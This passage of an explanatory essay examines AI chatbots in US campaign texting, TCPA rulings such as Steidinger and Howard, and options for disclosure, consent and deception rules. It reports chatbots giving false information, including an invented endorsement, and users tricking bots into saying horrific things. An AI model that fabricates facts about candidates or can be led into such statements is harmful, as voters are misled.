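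Wisconsin Public Radio also reported that Convos, unlike ChatGPT, relies only on data from its client. Limiting the agent to the client's documents could reduce invented facts, though a system that answers unforeseen questions in any language presumably still uses a language model to write its replies. The limit also means that one side chooses the material behind every answer.

Taylor's campaign did not defend the chatbot. A spokesperson said the campaign couldn't control outside groups and that voters should examine the candidates independently. A limit on what each candidate sends would therefore not have covered these texts.

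### What candidates and critics said

Some candidates used the agents reluctantly. Ace Parsi, a Democrat running for Congress in West Virginia, had drafted a proposal to block data centers that lacked local support and called himself "personally pretty against AI". He told CBS News (*Campaign texts, now powered by AI*) that using AI chatbots was probably the most complicated decision of his campaign. He justified it as another way to make people feel that someone was listening to them.

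NPR's sources thought Republicans were adopting AI faster, and Wilson attributed this partly to Democratic concerns about the environment and labor unions. But the Wisconsin group and Parsi were both on the Democratic side, and any count is unreliable because candidates are reluctant to discuss their methods.

Companies that sell ordinary campaign texting were more critical, though they also compete with the AI vendors. Josh Justice, who runs the peer-to-peer platform Peerly, thought it was unethical for generative AI to communicate with voters but accepted using it to analyze data or guide volunteers. Nathan Rifkin of Scale to Win, which serves progressive groups, warned that chatbots can give false information and that users can lead them to say "some pretty horrific things", which is worse when the bot writes as the candidate.

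The voters in these accounts were mostly annoyed by the number of texts. Stefanie Party, who moved to Ohio from Chile, received up to five political texts a day. She said she couldn't tell who sent them, and that AI answers claiming to offer good information wouldn't change that.

Campaigns in California and North Dakota had to tell recipients in the first message if they were texting with a virtual assistant, and New Jersey was considering a disclosure rule. No federal rule required disclosure. Convos encouraged its clients to disclose the AI but didn't require it, according to Campaigns & Elections.

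### *McLaughlin v. McKesson*

While these companies were finding customers, two rulings weakened the federal law on texts. *McLaughlin v. McKesson* (2025) arose from a chiropractic clinic's lawsuit over unsolicited fax advertisements, which the TCPA also restricts. During the case, the FCC announced that the Act's fax rules didn't apply to people who receive faxes through an online service. The trial judge treated the FCC's view as binding and ruled for McKesson on those faxes, and the Ninth Circuit agreed.

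The Supreme Court reversed in June 2025. As Kilpatrick's *TCPA – Is a Text Message a "Telephone Call"?* explains, trial judges must now interpret the Act themselves, and they must give the FCC's reading "appropriate respect" but may reject it.

This reopened the question of whether a text is one of the "calls" the Act regulates. The question had seemed settled because the FCC stated in 2003 that the autodialer restriction covered texts as well as voice calls, but judges no longer had to accept that reading.

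*McLaughlin* can also hurt senders. The 2020 ruling on peer-to-peer texting came from the FCC's staff, so a judge may now decide that a volunteer who clicks "send" every two seconds is not dialing manually. After *Duguid* this matters little to a campaign that texts from a list, but it would matter if Congress broadened the definition of an autodialer and left the details to the FCC.

### *Steidinger v. Blackstone*

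The Seventh Circuit applied *McLaughlin* in *Steidinger v. Blackstone Medical Services*, decided on July 14, 2026. Blackstone sold home sleep tests, and the plaintiffs said it kept sending them marketing texts after they asked it to stop. They sued under the TCPA provision that lets a person recover damages after receiving more than one "telephone call" within 12 months in violation of the do-not-call rules.

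The judges ruled unanimously that a text is not a "telephone call" in that provision, for two main reasons (Steptoe, 2026). In 1991 a telephone call meant communication by sound, and nobody sent a text message until the following year. Congress also defined a broader term in nearby provisions, "telephone solicitation", to include a "call or message", so the narrower term presumably left messages out.

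The plaintiffs argued that Congress had wanted to stop intrusive telemarketing generally. The judges answered that Congress had also worried about calls tying up emergency lines, and that "[s]pam text messages don't pose this risk", according to McTigue, Slawe and colleagues in *7th Circuit Finds That the Private Right of Action in Section 227(c)*. The answer is partly persuasive, but congressional committees in 1991 also worried about the number of calls, a problem that texts share.

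*Federal Appeals Court Holds Texts Are Not "Telephone Calls" Under Section 227(c)(5)* (Eichhorn and Desilme, 2026) lists several limits on the ruling. The decision binds courts only in Illinois, Indiana and Wisconsin. It stops private do-not-call suits over texts, but the FCC can still enforce the do-not-call rules. People can still sue under state laws, or over texts sent with an autodialer, which a separate part of the Act restricts.

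Several federal trial judges have reached the opposite result. *Another Court Concludes that Text Messages Count as "Telephone Calls"* (Backman and Taub, 2026) describes a January ruling in Texas against the car dealer Fiesta Nissan, in which the judge relied on dictionaries, common usage and the Act's protective purpose. Judges in Louisiana and Pennsylvania allowed similar claims in February and June, according to Fox Rothschild's *Courts Divided Over Whether Text Messages Are Telephone Calls Under TCPA*. Orrick's *Court allows putative class action to proceed* (2026) reported that a northern Illinois judge did the same in the spring, noting that Congress had amended the Act in 2018 without excluding texts, but *Steidinger* has since superseded that ruling. Two Florida judges had taken the Seventh Circuit's position before it ruled, and one wrote that "no ordinary person" would think of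 a text as a telephone call.

### Whether the do-not-call rules reach political texts

They don't, because they cover only attempts to sell something. A text urging someone to vote for Taylor or asking for a donation doesn't propose a purchase. A campaign that texted advertisements for its hats would be a harder case.

*Steidinger* therefore did not affect recipients of ordinary political texts, who never had the right to sue that it took away. Its reasoning could still help campaigns if other judges extended it to the autodialer rule. If a text were not a "call" under that rule either, a campaign could text random numbers without consent. The Seventh Circuit did not extend its reasoning that far, and it distinguished its earlier autodialer cases instead of overruling them.

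The Ninth Circuit rejected that extension in January 2026, holding in *Howard v. Republican National Committee* that a text is a call under the rules on autodialers and artificial voices. Without deferring to the FCC, the court reasoned that to call is to try to communicate by telephone and that an arriving text interrupts a person much as a ring does.

Fox Rothschild called this a split with the Seventh Circuit. Steptoe, which advises businesses on how to defend such suits, replied that *Howard* concerned a different part of the Act and that its conclusion about texts wasn't necessary to the result. The holdings can coexist, but the reasoning is hard to reconcile because one of the two provisions in *Howard* uses the phrase "telephone call", which the Seventh Circuit read as covering only sound.

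### A recorded voice inside a text

*Howard* also limited the voice rule in a way that matters for AI. In October 2020 the Republican National Committee sent Jacob Howard, an Arizona resident, an unsolicited text urging him to vote, with a video of Ivanka Trump that he could play by tapping a button. He sued, claiming that the text used a recorded voice.

The committee won by two votes to one. The majority reasoned that the Act forbids making or initiating a call with a recorded voice, so it covers only a voice that begins the call. The text Howard received began with written words and a silent video file, and he would have heard the recording only by choosing to play it. Judge Rawlinson objected in dissent that Congress never wrote the word "begin" into the rule. EPIC made a similar criticism in the title of *Divided Ninth Circuit Panel Invents "Choose to Listen" Exemption* (2026).

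The same reasoning would presumably protect a text carrying an AI-generated clip of the candidate's voice, even if each voter got a different clip. The judges also wrote that a call would not violate the Act if a live caller started the conversation and then offered to play a recording or run an automated survey, so a volunteer could apparently greet a voter and then hand the call to an AI voice.

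### Five ways to contact 100,000 cellphones

Suppose a candidate for the US House wants to reach 100,000 cellphone users in 30 days. The campaign takes their numbers from a voter file, has nobody's consent, and uses no equipment that can generate telephone numbers. The table applies five rules from earlier sections to five methods of reaching them. "Allowed" means that the campaign doesn't need consent under that rule taken alone. The last column covers the Federal Election Commission's threshold of 500 similar calls, which triggers disclosure of who paid. An asterisk marks a prediction from the rule's wording, because no court appears to have decided the question.

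| Method | FCC's 2003 reading | *Duguid* reading | Voice rule | 2020 peer-to-peer ruling | 500-message threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volunteers dial by hand and talk | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed | Does not arise | Exceeds it |
| Volunteers click to send scripted texts | Disputed* | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed if every text needs a click* | Exceeds it if a text is a call* |
| A person clicks the first text and AI holds the conversation | Probably needs consent* | Allowed | Allowed | Probably no protection* | First texts as above; replies probably don't count* |
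| Software sends and answers everything | Needs consent | Allowed | Allowed | No protection* | Probably below it if every text differs* |
| An AI voice calls | Needs consent | Allowed | Needs consent* | Does not help | Exceeds it if the calls are similar* |

Volunteers who dial by hand and talk face no consent rule. They are also the only group in the table that clearly exceeds the 500-call threshold, because they read from one script.

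Volunteers who click to send texts are safe under *Duguid*, because the software has no number generator. Under the FCC's 2003 reading, the result would depend on whether a click for each text counts as human intervention, and no court appears to have decided that. Under the FCC staff's 2020 ruling, a click for each text is enough if the platform can't send without one. It is uncertain whether the election threshold applies to texts, because its definition mentions "telephone calls" and *Howard* and *Steidinger* suggest different answers about whether that phrase includes them.

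When a person clicks to send the first text and AI conducts the conversation, the replies are probably lawful even under the 2003 reading, since a voter who texts a question has in effect agreed to an answer. The first text is harder to defend, because a system that can answer by itself has the capacity to send without a person, and the FCC's test concerned capacity. People suing the Trump campaign in 2020 made a similar argument about instant replies to "stop". The same capacity would probably take the campaign outside the 2020 ruling. That wouldn't make the system an autodialer, though, because the ruling describes only one kind of system that isn't an autodialer and doesn't rule out others.

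When software sends and answers everything, the 2003 reading clearly requires consent. Appeals courts in California and New York applied that approach to list-texting systems before *Duguid*. The campaign needs no consent under present law. If the AI also writes a different opening text for each voter, the texts may not be "substantially similar", so the campaign could avoid the election threshold too. Of the four methods that don't use an AI voice, the most automated would then face the fewest rules.

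AI voice calls need consent because of the voice, even when the dialer is lawful under *Duguid*. In late 2023, an AI caller named Ashley made thousands of calls to likely primary voters for Shamaine Daniels, a Democratic congressional candidate, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *A Pa. congressional candidate became the first in the world to use...* (2023). Private suits could still test the FCC's 2024 ruling that AI voices count as artificial. Law360's *Mass Tort Firms Hit With Suit Over AI Solicitation Calls* reports one in Texas, against law firms accused of using AI calls to find clients.

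### Similar conversations under different rules

A voter can't tell whether a person or a server sent the first text, and if the same AI then answers with the same words, the conversation is the same either way. Under the 2003 reading, the campaign's liability could still have depended on which system sent that text. *Duguid* removed this inconsistency by allowing both systems.

The difference in liability between text and voice is now much larger. A campaign that uses a language model to discuss a tax plan with 100,000 people in writing owes nothing, but it would owe $500 a call, or $50 million, if a synthetic voice presented the same facts by phone without consent.

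Regulating AI voice calls more strictly than texts partly makes sense, because a call demands an immediate answer and can imitate the candidate's voice. But the evidence that AI persuades better than trained people comes from written conversations, which the voice rule doesn't cover. The stricter rule therefore applies to the medium whose persuasive effects have been studied less.

*Howard* suggests that a short greeting from a live person could change which side of the legal line an AI voice call falls on. If a quarter of the 100,000 people answered and volunteers spent 15 seconds greeting each one before handing over to an AI, the greetings would take about 104 hours. The campaign could use a predictive dialer so that volunteers didn't have to wait for people to answer. But it would be relying on other courts to follow a remark in the Ninth Circuit's opinion that was only an example and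 didn't concern AI.

Another problem with the 500-message threshold is that it applies more clearly to volunteers who repeat a script than to software that never repeats a message. A threshold for AI conversations would have to count the people contacted, regardless of how similar the messages are.

### Disclosure

A law could instead depend on whether the voter knows that a machine is answering. California's and North Dakota's rules for campaign texts work this way. They cost little, leave the campaign free to contact anyone, and let the voter decide whether to continue. They also cover both fully automated conversations and those in which a person clicks to send each message, since the voter is talking to a machine either way. Carroll himself told Deseret News that personalized outreach will work only if campaigns are open about using AI instead of volunteers.

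Many people will understand that "I'm a virtual assistant", the phrase in the Wisconsin text, refers to an AI, but some may take it to mean a human assistant working remotely. A notice in the first message is also easy to miss in a conversation that lasts for hours. Convos gives its clients detailed reports on the questions, concerns and frustrations that voters express, so a voter who asks about school funding is also, in effect, answering a survey. A notice that mentions only AI doesn't disclose this.

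Campaigns have mixed incentives to comply. Andrew Missey, Convos's other founder, said that some people write more when they know they are texting an AI, but called this anecdotal. FiftyPlusOne's *AI campaign ads are becoming more common* (2026) argues that Americans' distrust of AI could make AI advertising backfire, which would tempt a campaign to leave the notice out. Proving that a campaign had left it out would require the campaign's own records.

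The old argument about clicking can also return if an AI drafts every reply and a volunteer approves each one with a tap. Justice accepts AI that guides volunteers, and a volunteer who reads and corrects the drafts is doing real work, unlike one who approves a draft every two seconds. The campaign could claim in both cases that a person was answering. Legislators could require the notice whenever software wrote most of the words. That rule would also cover a volunteer who asks a chatbot to polish her message, but the only added burden would be a short label.

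A notice also doesn't limit the number of messages. Stefanie Party would still get five texts a day, each labeled. If disclosure doesn't change how persuasive messages are, as one American experiment found, it protects a voter's ability to choose but doesn't reduce the influence of a campaign that can afford more conversations.

### Consent

A consent rule would address the number of contacts more directly. Congress required consent for recorded voices in 1991, and that requirement has held up better than the autodialer definition. A similar rule could require consent before software converses with someone by text or voice. The campaigns in the last three rows of the table would then all need consent, and they couldn't avoid the requirement by redesigning the dialer.

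Deciding when a voter has consented is difficult. In Wisconsin the AI answered only people who had written back. If a reply counts as consent, the rule would have changed nothing for the 10,000 who replied, and the other 1.1 million would still have received the first text. If the campaign needs consent before that text, it can contact only people who signed up earlier.

That stricter version would favor established campaigns. An incumbent or a national party already has a list of supporters who gave their numbers, while a challenger such as Parsi may have few. It would also limit the AI mainly to conversations with people who already support the campaign. This might limit persuasion, but it would do less to reduce pressure on supporters to donate, and the petition experiments found AI effective at moving people who already support a cause.

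A middle course would allow each sender one unsolicited text offering an AI conversation and require the voter to reply with an explicit "yes" before the conversation starts. Compliance would be easy to check, and voters who said yes would know what they were agreeing to. But voters could still get one text from every campaign and outside group. If the law applied only to politics, it would face the constitutional problem that defeated Montana's robocall law. If it applied to everyone, it would also cover a shop's customer-service bot, even though customers hardly need protection from answers to their own questions.

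### Deception

A deception rule would target the harm many critics describe. It would apply to a volunteer who lies about polling hours as well as to a chatbot that invents an endorsement, and it would allow an honest answer sent to a million people. State deepfake laws don't serve this purpose for texts. Deseret News pointed out that they don't govern how chatbots describe candidates. It also quoted consultant Matt Lusty, who said that in 2024 ChatGPT recommended a candidate to him based on a Trump endorsement the candidate didn't have.

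Deception laws usually depend on what a person knew or intended, and a campaign may not expect its chatbot's false answers. Prosecutors would have to show that the campaign instructed the software to mislead, or that it learned of the errors and did nothing. A legislature could make campaigns responsible for whatever their agents write. That would encourage testing, but a small campaign might then be liable for one wrong answer in 10,000 that an opponent tricked the bot into giving, the danger Rifkin described.

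Such a rule would also require officials to judge political claims, which manner rules avoid. They could limit it to questions with a definite answer, such as when the election is, where to vote, or whether the sender is really the candidate. It would then still be legal for an agent to mention only the favorable parts of a judge's record, as it is for a human canvasser now.

Dietram Scheufele, who studies communication technology at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, worried that AI lets people spread misinformation at scale while responding to events almost in real time. Evidence of such misinformation is easier to obtain from text conversations than from phone calls, because a text conversation leaves a copy on the voter's phone and the vendor holds the rest. A law could require campaigns to keep the transcripts for a fixed period and produce them in an investigation. Vendors already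 analyze the conversations, so keeping them would add little cost. Because the transcripts would contain thousands of voters' political opinions, the law would also have to prevent campaigns from using the requirement as an excuse to build a permanent file on each voter.
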